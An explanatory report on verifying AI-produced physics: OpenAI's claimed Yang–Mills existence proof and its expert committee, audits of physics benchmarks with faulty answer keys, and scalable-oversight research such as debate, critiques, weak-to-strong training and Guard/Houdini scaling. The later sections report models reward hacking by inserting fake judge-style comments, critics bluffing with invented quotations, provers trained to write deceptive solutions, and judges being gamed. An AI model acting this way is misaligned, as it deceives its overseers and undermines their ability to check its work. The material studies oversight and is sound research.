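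Physicists make predictions from the theory by taking a weighted average over every possible configuration of the field. The field has a value at every point of spacetime, so this is an average over infinitely many variables, and nobody had shown that it has a definite meaning. Computer simulations avoid the problem by replacing spacetime with a grid. A grid with 32 points in each of the four directions has about a million points and 4.2 million links between neighbors. The simulation assigns a variable to each link, so the average becomes a very large but ordinary integral. Physicists calculated the mass of the proton on grids like this, repeating the calculation with finer spacings and extrapolating to a spacing of zero.

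Existence means, roughly, that the results approach definite values as the grid's spacing shrinks to zero and its size grows without limit. Those values must also satisfy the requirements of any relativistic quantum theory, for instance that probabilities are never negative and that no signal travels faster than light.

This does not always work. The $\varphi^4$ theory, one of the simplest theories of an interacting field, looks unremarkable on a grid. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that in four dimensions its interactions disappear as the spacing goes to zero, leaving particles that pass through one another without effect. Physicists expected Yang–Mills theory to behave better, because its force weakens at short distances, but they had no proof.

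The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

It is easy to get the formal statement of existence wrong. If it required only a quantum field theory in four dimensions that satisfies the general requirements, a theory of particles that never interact would be enough. Mathematicians have known for decades that such a theory satisfies them, so the statement would be easy to prove but would not be about Yang–Mills theory, much like the careless version of Goldbach's conjecture. In their official description of the prize problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten therefore also ask for agreement with physicists' usual calculations at short distances.

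### OpenAI's proof and the committee

OpenAI announced its proof on October 26, 2026, along with results in mathematics and computer science. Its claim in physics went well beyond the prize problem. It started with pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains gluons but no quarks, then moved to quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and ended with a grand unified theory that covers the whole Standard Model of particle physics, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). OpenAI asked a group of outside experts to "shepherd" each of the three sets of results. The experts would verify and explain the proofs, check which earlier work the proofs used, and decide how to publish them.

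For physics, OpenAI approached David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for discovering that the force in Yang–Mills theory weakens at short distances. Gross formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe has spent much of his career putting such theories on a firm mathematical footing, and Douglas had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The 4gravitons blogger thinks OpenAI chose Gross largely to win the approval of someone physicists respect. That may be so, but the committee included people who knew exactly what a proof would have to show.

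On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the written proof. They were working on Buzzard's first question, which a computer cannot answer. Two days later, mathematicians were pressing them to publish the proof, and they hoped to release the Lean code the following week and the 1,147 written pages later (Lausson, 2026, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A week after that, nobody yet fully understood the proof, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*.

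Douglas and colleagues announced in their fourth statement, on November 25, that they had finished checking the first part, on pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

This is probably the best example so far of people verifying a theoretical physics result whose proof they could not fully follow. They needed to know what a theory must do to count as Yang–Mills theory and to state this precisely enough for a computer to check, but they did not need to find the proof themselves or read all of it. If the system had proved something easier instead, the stronger tests might have revealed this.

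But the committee had advantages that the judges of a new law might not have. Physicists had argued for decades about what existence should mean, and one committee member had co-written the official description of the problem. Even so, the first formal theorem was too weak, and it took experts to notice. If an AI system proposes a theory built on new concepts, nobody will have a list of requirements ready, and the only description of what the theory should do may come from the system itself.

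### Missing credit and the dispute over withholding

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. The omission doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, and no kernel could have detected it. But it is unfair to the people who did that work and makes the proof harder to assess. If a proof cites its sources, experts can tell which parts use methods they already know and concentrate on the rest.

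The committee had withheld the material until it had checked it, which annoyed many people. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had a particular interest in the details because they had been using AI on the same problem and had posted their unfinished work online. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own result came earlier, but outsiders could not compare the two approaches while only one was public.

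Yet OpenAI had also faced criticism for publishing. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group that had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. These are objections to doing the research at all, so a slower release would not have answered them. But a careful check before publication might have caught the sign error in the three retracted papers, or at least made clear which Lean files did not cover the main theorem.

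Douglas and colleagues defend the delay on similar grounds. They had not expected or asked for OpenAI's claim, and they thought they had a responsibility to check it before distributing it. After finding that the theorem was weak and that credit was missing, they concluded that a group like theirs should hold such material for a short, fixed period so that it can appear with an account of what it establishes. They compare this to the way preprint server moderators hold new papers for a few days.

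Their experience shows that someone needs to check the statement, but not that the check has to come before publication, since outsiders with the Lean code could also have found the weakness, perhaps sooner. OpenAI had already announced the result, so the delay did not prevent a premature claim and only kept people from examining the evidence for it. The committee accepts that both sides have good arguments and that a group should not set the policy it applies. It wants physicists to settle the matter in an open discussion, preferably run by a professional society. Until then it will not hold anything back, and on November 25 it released all the OpenAI material it still had, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew of.

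### Consistent theories and the actual world

The proof of existence does not change the evidence that Yang–Mills theory describes nature. That evidence comes from decades of measurements at particle accelerators, while the theorem would be true even in a universe with no strong nuclear force. Pure Yang–Mills theory does not describe our universe, because the theory has no quarks.

Each Yang–Mills theory is built on a symmetry group, and the groups SU(2), SU(3), SU(4) and so on give an infinite series of theories. The prize problem asks for a proof that covers all these groups and others. Physicists know from experiments that the strong force corresponds to SU(3), not from any contradiction in the other theories.

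In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow used one of the other groups, SU(5), in an elegant theory that unified the strong force with electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force. The theory predicted that protons decay, with an average lifetime of roughly $10^{30}$ years. Physicists watched thousands of tons of water for the flashes of light that such decays would produce, and saw none. They now know that the lifetime for the main predicted decay is more than $10^{34}$ years. A machine-checked proof that the theory was consistent would not have changed that result. Likewise, whatever the committee concludes about the mathematics of the grand unified theory in OpenAI's announcement will not change the results of experiments that test it.

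A consistency check can still count against a theory. The interactions in $\varphi^4$ theory disappear as the lattice spacing goes to zero, so it cannot exactly describe interacting particles at all distances, however well it works as an approximation. A proof of existence rules out this problem for Yang–Mills theory. It may also help where physicists disagree about whether an approximation is valid, since they can appeal to the exact theory.

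For the superconductor formula, the most useful theorem would derive it from the accepted equations for electrons and atomic nuclei. Such a theorem would be difficult to write because derivations in this field usually drop terms that physicists expect to be small. In Lean, the system could drop a term only by proving a limit on the resulting error or by adding an assumption that the term is negligible. Adding assumptions is easier, but a long list of them could hide the derivation's weak point. If two of the assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to no material. The physicists should therefore also ask for a proof that at least one possible material satisfies all the assumptions.

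Laboratories would still have to measure the transition temperatures, but a checked derivation would make a failed prediction much more informative. If the formula is wrong about a new material, and the sample and the measurement are sound, then at least one listed assumption does not hold for that material. The physicists can go through the list and measure what they can, as astronomers did with the orbit of Uranus, without wondering whether there is a mistake in the thousand pages of derivation.

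## Experts grading machine answers in physics

Few derivations in physics exist in a form that a proof checker can read, so physicists mostly rely on other physicists to judge them. In 2026 several groups had experts grade the work of AI systems. When some of these groups checked the answers marked wrong, they often found the mistake in the answer key.

### Fifty answers that are hard to guess

Chandra and colleagues wanted their benchmark, TheoPhysEval, to test research-level physics without anyone having to read the solutions. They asked specialists for problems whose answers had never been published. Contributors sometimes took these from their research notes, but more often they changed something in a calculation from a recent paper. One problem moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

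The answer to such a problem is often a formula that people can write in many ways. A program may fail to recognize two versions as equal, and an AI model that compares them may also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues therefore turned the formulas into numbers. One contributor had asked how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version gives values for quantities such as the axion's speed and the solid's refractive index, and asks for the rate at two axion masses. Some problems also include values that don't affect the answer. If an answer has four significant figures, someone who knows its rough size still has only a 1 in 9,000 chance of guessing it.

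With web search and tools for running code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems (98%), at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Without web search it solved 46. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so GPT-6 Astra's 98% is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

The problem it missed is the one most like finding a law. The task is to find a short differential equation that produces a given curve, and no model succeeded. Kagan-Kans calls the problem something of a trick question, and a single problem is weak evidence anyway. But Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers do have to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data.

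### A dispute over the answer key

GPT-6 Astra's first score was lower because some of the experts' own solutions were wrong. By Kagan-Kans's account, the model seemed at first to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The physicists gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked it to find its mistakes, and it replied that the humans had made the errors. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions the experts had to correct, but the rise from nearly 90% to 98% suggests four or five.

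The request assumed that the model had made a mistake, so a model that just went along with its users would have found one in its own work. The experts could also check the objections by redoing the calculation, rather than by judging how convincing they sounded. Together, these points are fairly good evidence that the errors were real.

The evidence that the remaining answers are right is weaker. The physicists rechecked answers when the model disagreed with the key, but they had no such reason to recheck an answer on which both agreed. Two separate calculations will rarely give the same wrong number by chance, but they can if both use the same wrong formula from the literature. Removing web search had only a small effect, which suggests that the models have memorized much of that literature. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. Rechecking only the disagreements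 could also raise the model's score but never lower it.

### Six benchmarks, graded again

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led team (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem on a larger scale. They tested models on six widely used physics benchmarks and had physicists sort the apparent failures by cause.

The model was sometimes wrong, but sometimes its answer was right and the grader, usually a program, failed to recognize it. In one problem about a rope around three balls of weight $P$, the model gave the tension as $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the answer key had $\sqrt6P/18$. These are equal, but the program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the answer no credit.

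In other cases, the question or the answer key was at fault. One problem concerns the angles $\theta$ between four stars as two observers see them, and asks for

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}.$$

The key had $-\sqrt2$, which must be wrong because a cosine is never more than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of this fraction can be negative. The model had given the correct answer, $2-\sqrt2$. Another problem requires the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

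| Benchmark | Model error | Grader error | Flawed question or key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 8 | 4 | 86 | 98 |
| PHYBench | 3 | 40 | 13 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 0 | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| CritPt | 5 | Unknown | 21 | 26 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 2 | Unknown | 30 | 32 |
| All six | 19 | 95 | 194 | 308 |

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on public exercises and examinations or resemble them in difficulty. On these three, only 4 of the 152 audited cases were model errors. Because of how the team selected the cases, this low count does not show that the model is almost never wrong.

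For the first four benchmarks in the table, the reviewers examined only questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, it had up to five attempts. A model that answers correctly will fail all five if the answer key is wrong. If the key is right and the model has an independent 20% chance of error on each attempt, it will fail all five on only about one in 3,000 questions. The selection therefore picks up faulty keys but leaves out most of the model's occasional errors. After the team removed the flawed questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 21% of its attempts wrong, although model errors made up only 8% of the audited cases.

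The labeling also favors the model, because each case received only one label and a flawed question or answer key took precedence over a model error. A wrong answer to a badly written question therefore did not count against the model.

The audit is more informative about the answer keys. Reviewers found flaws in 86 of the 202 text-only questions in HLE-Physics (43%), and the true share could be higher because they didn't examine questions the model had apparently got right. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they checked every question they selected, regardless of the model's answer, and found flaws in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56, respectively. Experts had written all three benchmarks specifically to test AI models.

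The reviewers' reliability was mixed. For the first four benchmarks, they were physics PhD students, and in 196 cases two of them labeled the same question. They disagreed in 56 of these cases (29%), and a third review settled each disagreement. In 34 of the 56, both reviewers thought the model was not at fault but disagreed about whether to blame the grader or the benchmark. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error.

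CritPt shows how hard it can be to tell which experts are right. Its official solutions are not public, so the auditors derived their own, with one specialist per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against these solutions on the 56 audited problems, before anyone had changed a question, compared with its published score of 32% on all 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in grading. That seems likely, since a separate review commissioned by Anthropic also led to corrections, in 31 problem statements. But the auditors could use AI tools, provided they verified the results themselves, and a specialist who works with a model may adopt its mistakes. Comparing the auditors' solutions with the official ones would help show how often this happened.

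### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A correct final answer does not guarantee a sound derivation. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three AI models wrote to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Physics. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. A benchmark like TheoPhysEval, which compares only numbers, would count all 24 as successes. The count of 24 is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them.

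In a pilot study, six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. But they agreed on which step contained the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighboring steps counted as a match. Unclear rules caused some of this disagreement. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat passages in which a model tries an idea and then drops it, and the team later wrote a rule for this. Still, two specialists who both say that a derivation fails may be pointing to different errors, and one of these may not be an error.

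Yeadon and colleagues also found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. This rate is much lower than in the Yale audit, but the two can't be compared directly because they had already dropped multiple-choice questions and questions that needed no real reasoning, and they counted ambiguous questions separately.

Models look less capable when graders mark the derivation as well as the result. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 63 published derivations into parts and required an argument for each. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right on average but completed only 68% of the derivations. In 20 of the 31 parts it got wrong, the argument was incomplete or unsupported, such as when the model stated a result without deriving it. A missing argument can matter as much as a wrong one to someone checking whether a new law follows from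 accepted physics.

### Thirty referees and ten proofs

Mathematicians have tried grading complete arguments by hand in First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose human solutions are unpublished. The first round had no formal grading, and some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second round, the organizers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 referees for 39 submissions (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). In three of the ten problems, an AI system's argument differed from the known solution (*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, 2026), so the referees could not simply compare the two.

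The third round, in October 2026, used ten problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes double-blind grading with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (credit for earlier work). Two or three referees assessed each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

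| System | Main AI model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, with another | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Wrong proofs received negative scores, so submitting one was worse than submitting none. Siege declined to answer five problems, which saved the referees some work, but two of the five proofs it submitted were not good enough. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, and every proof it submitted had major errors.

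The scores for citations and exposition were lower than the number of solved problems might suggest. First Proof (2026) reports that referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Bad writing and missing citations both make an argument slower to check. The Yang–Mills committee also found missing citations, in a proof about a hundred times as long as the longest human solution here.

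These experts graded under unusually good conditions. They knew that each problem had a short solution, they met in person for two days, and the organizers limited each system to one attempt per problem. No one would know in advance that a proposed law of nature had a short derivation, or any valid derivation at all.

### More papers than reviewers can read

In the third round, thirty referees graded at most 45 solutions in two days. At that pace, they would need about 32 working days to grade the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on October 6, even if the papers were as short as the solutions and the referees knew all the fields involved.

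In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call that release industrial pollution. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that people come to believe a theorem because others have read it, criticized it, generalized it and used it. That process depends on human attention, which they think mass-produced proofs will exhaust. They argue this without measuring it, and they probably underrate how much a proof checker can take over. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that a journal asks referees five questions at once, and that correctness is the one they are least able to guarantee for a long proof. If a computer settles correctness, referees have more time for the other questions, such as whether the exposition is adequate. Physicists benefit less, because most of their derivations have no formal version.

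On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. In July it had warned authors that they could be suspended for a year if they submitted unchecked output from a language model. According to CERN Courier (2026), that warning was a response to a growing number of AI-generated papers, and moderators look for evidence such as citations of papers that don't exist.

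These rules are only indirect evidence of the load on reviewers, because moderators screen papers but do not referee them. A cap on the number of papers also does not limit their length, so a thousand-page derivation counts the same as a ten-page paper.

### Confirming an error and finding one

The experts who wrote the TheoPhysEval problems knew the calculations better than anyone, but they missed errors of their own that they could confirm once the model had pointed them out. Confirming an error is easier than finding one because the reader only has to examine the step in question instead of every step. An AI system that points out errors can therefore make an expert much more effective, which is the idea behind debate and other aids for judges.

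But a persuasive model might also talk an expert out of a right answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested something similar on AI models by having seven of them look for errors in written solutions, given an answer labeled as known to be correct. When the label was false and the answer matched the wrong conclusion of a flawed solution, the share of flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they received the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they received no answer. When a falsely labeled answer contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the models reported a nonexistent error in the middle of the reasoning.

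Physicists may be harder to mislead, and a false label is different from an argument. Neither TheoPhysEval nor the Yale audit tested whether an expert would give up a correct solution. The PhD students in the Yale audit all saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, so it's hard to say how much the reviews influenced them without a comparison group. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues sensibly asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

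The superconductor group could use the same precaution. Suppose a second AI system reports that a limit on page 30 of the derivation is wrong. One specialist could rework that step before seeing the objection, while another reads the objection and tries to refute it. If the step produces a number, the group can compare numerical results instead of arguments.

A report of no errors is harder to interpret. To estimate how often the checkers miss errors, the group could plant ten in a copy of the derivation and count how many the checkers find. If they find six, they would have roughly a 40% chance of missing a real error. The true chance is probably higher, since Yeadon and colleagues warn that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Someone also has to understand a page to plant a convincing error on it, which rules out most of the pages that depend on the unfamiliar definition.

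## Experiments with judges weaker than the system they judge

The physicists behind TheoPhysEval could confirm errors in their own solutions once a model had pointed them out. Researchers in scalable oversight hope to generalize this by having a second AI model help a judge who could not assess the first model's work alone. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains that a judge less competent than a system can watch everything it does and still not know whether the system is right.

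Experimenters often compare a method with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be true or false. A method that does no better than consultancy gives the judge little protection against a persuasive model.

### Finding one bad step by halving

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that models trained to win debates would learn to argue for the truth.

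Suppose a model has written a derivation with 1,024 steps, and step 700 is wrong. Spot checks would probably miss it, but a critic that knows where the error is can point to the half of the derivation that contains it, steps 513 to 1,024. The critic then narrows the range to steps 513 to 768, and then to steps 641 to 768. After ten halvings only step 700 is left, and the judge checks whether it follows from the lines before it. A critic that falsely claims an error will lose, because every path through a correct derivation ends at a correct step. A derivation with a million steps needs only twenty halvings.

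Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge's share of the work can stay this small even for very hard problems. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can do a calculation, the judge needs to inspect at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits of a debate about it. That is 13 bits for 1,024 gates and about 23 for a million.

Halving works less well on the superconductor derivation. If step 700 uses the definition that none of the specialists has seen, the critic leads them to a line they cannot judge. Step 700 might also drop a supposedly small term, and checking that it is small could take a calculation as long as the rest of the derivation. And in a case like the Rayleigh–Jeans law, there is no bad step to find because the reasoning is sound and the assumptions are wrong.

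### When neither model can find the flaw

Sometimes both models can detect that an argument is wrong but cannot locate the error. Suppose one model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The model divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to pick the right range, the critic would have to find a factor, and no publicly known method can do that for such a number in a reasonable time, so the critic has to guess. The debate then almost certainly ends at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge sides with the wrong model.

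The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when a critic can tell that an argument contains a mistake but cannot find it. Suppose a critic searches a 1,024-step derivation for an error by repeatedly choosing which half contains it. If the critic guesses each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error. Physicists could easily face this situation. A critic might notice that a proposed superconductor formula gives an absurd result for some simple material, and so know that its thousand-page derivation contains a mistake, but have no idea which page the mistake is on.

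Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover, the model defending the derivation, divides its claim into a few smaller ones. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and does not have to choose one to attack. The prover then picks a claim for which it thinks the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check. The prover earns a reward only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, in proportion to the size of that error.

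Suppose the prover divides the 1,024 steps into four groups, then divides one of those into four, and so on for five rounds. Neither model knows where the single error is, so the estimator gives each of the first four groups a 1 in 4 chance of containing it. The prover then picks one group. If that group is sound, as it probably is, the estimate was off by only 1/4. In the next round the estimate is off by 1/16, and by the fifth round by 1/1,024. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding an error that it cannot find either.

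The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the models can answer every smaller question that comes up when an honest prover divides a true claim. The second is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the whole. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

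A derivation is much more fragile, because one wrong step can ruin it. If each of four groups of steps has a 1% chance of containing an error, the whole can have a 4% chance, and the risk can grow fourfold again at every level. The protocol is guaranteed to take less work than checking the entire argument only if this growth factor is much smaller than the number of parts. In a chain of steps that must all hold, the growth factor equals the number of parts. The method therefore suits long derivations poorly and would work better for a case built from many independent measurements.

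The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. That is sensible for safety, but physicists who relied on it could miss a true law. The original version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, and three of the 2026 revision's authors found and fixed the error.

### Debates in front of people and weaker models

In the early experiments, the benefit of debate depended on what the judge was missing. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when judges answered questions about a passage they could not see but the debaters could, partly because the debaters could quote it. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton gave judges the same information as the debaters, and the benefit mostly shrank or disappeared. Physicists with a thousand-page derivation are in the same position as Kenton's judges, because they have all the pages but lack the ability to assess them.

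*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Instead of hiding a text from the judges, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants answered before and after the debate, and roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic.

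Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is only 53 correct answers from 92 judges, too few to show that the judges ended up better than the 50% expected from chance. Their confidence was informative, though. Across the debate conditions that the researchers pooled, judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

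Groups did best when their members voted separately and confident votes counted for more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In panels of copies of one model, discussion could do harm because members in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A group of specialists should probably write down their verdicts on a disputed step before they discuss it.

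Model judges had mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Replacing the physicists with a weaker model that everyone trusts would therefore be risky, at least without testing that model first.

### One critique may be enough

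In a simpler method, a model criticizes an answer once, without a debate. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 and 2024 that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the models also reported flaws that did not exist.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In consultancy, the strong model argued for its solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further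 rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge there at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests finding out in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

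Human experts can fail the second test too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In 40 cases they called a criticism correct without giving a specific reason. One scientist wrote that three criticisms of the same paper seemed reasonable, but admitted to not being an expert in the procedure.

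The critic need not always be a stronger model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On open trivia questions, where errors came from missing knowledge, a stronger critic did better.

### Training a model against a weak judge

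The models did not change during any of these experiments. If developers instead train a model by rewarding it whenever a judge accepts its answers, it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. The team trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of favorable votes. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavorable votes.

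Without the critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but accuracy also did not collapse after the peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

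The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. But a physicist who listens to a model trained this way would hear the kinds of arguments that persuaded an earlier judge. The judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so the experiment does not show whether debate improves the reasoning behind it.

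### Solutions written for a weak checker

A strong model can also learn to write solutions that a weaker one can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model alternated between two roles. In one it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the small model, and in the other for wrong solutions that did. They repeated this for several rounds, so that the small model learned from the deceptive solutions. Over these rounds, people with little time also became more accurate at checking the honest solutions, but less accurate at catching the deceptive ones.

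Training the larger model for checkability made it less accurate than training it for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The second, the translator, then learns to rewrite each solution so that a weak checker can follow it, while keeping the same answer.

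A translator might give the superconductor group a hundred readable pages instead of a thousand unreadable ones. But a translator that has to keep the formula might produce a readable argument for it even if the formula is wrong, so the group would have to check the new derivation as skeptically as the old one.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training aims to make a strong model perform better than the weaker model that teaches it. In the original experiments, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labeled new examples, making some mistakes. A large model learned from those labels. The hope is that the large model already has the relevant knowledge and will learn the task instead of copying the mistakes. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, GPT-4 often performed close to the level of GPT-3.5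 on language tasks, well above its teacher.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.6.

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a task in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97, nearly closing the gap. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was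 too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct labels. They never saw the labels, but they could use the scores to find out which methods worked. Physicists have no such score for unknown laws, so they could not select a training method this way. Even a good method would only make the model right more often. It might justify more initial confidence in the superconductor formula, but it would not give anyone a way to check it.

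### How success changes with the gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. The researchers modeled oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. In their version of debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.

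They had many models play both roles and used the results to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. If the Guard's score in a game is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard with the same score as its opponent wins half its games, and one 400 points behind wins one in eleven. Each model also has a general score, based on how people rate its answers on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's skill at a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with its general score, and levels off once it has mastered the game.

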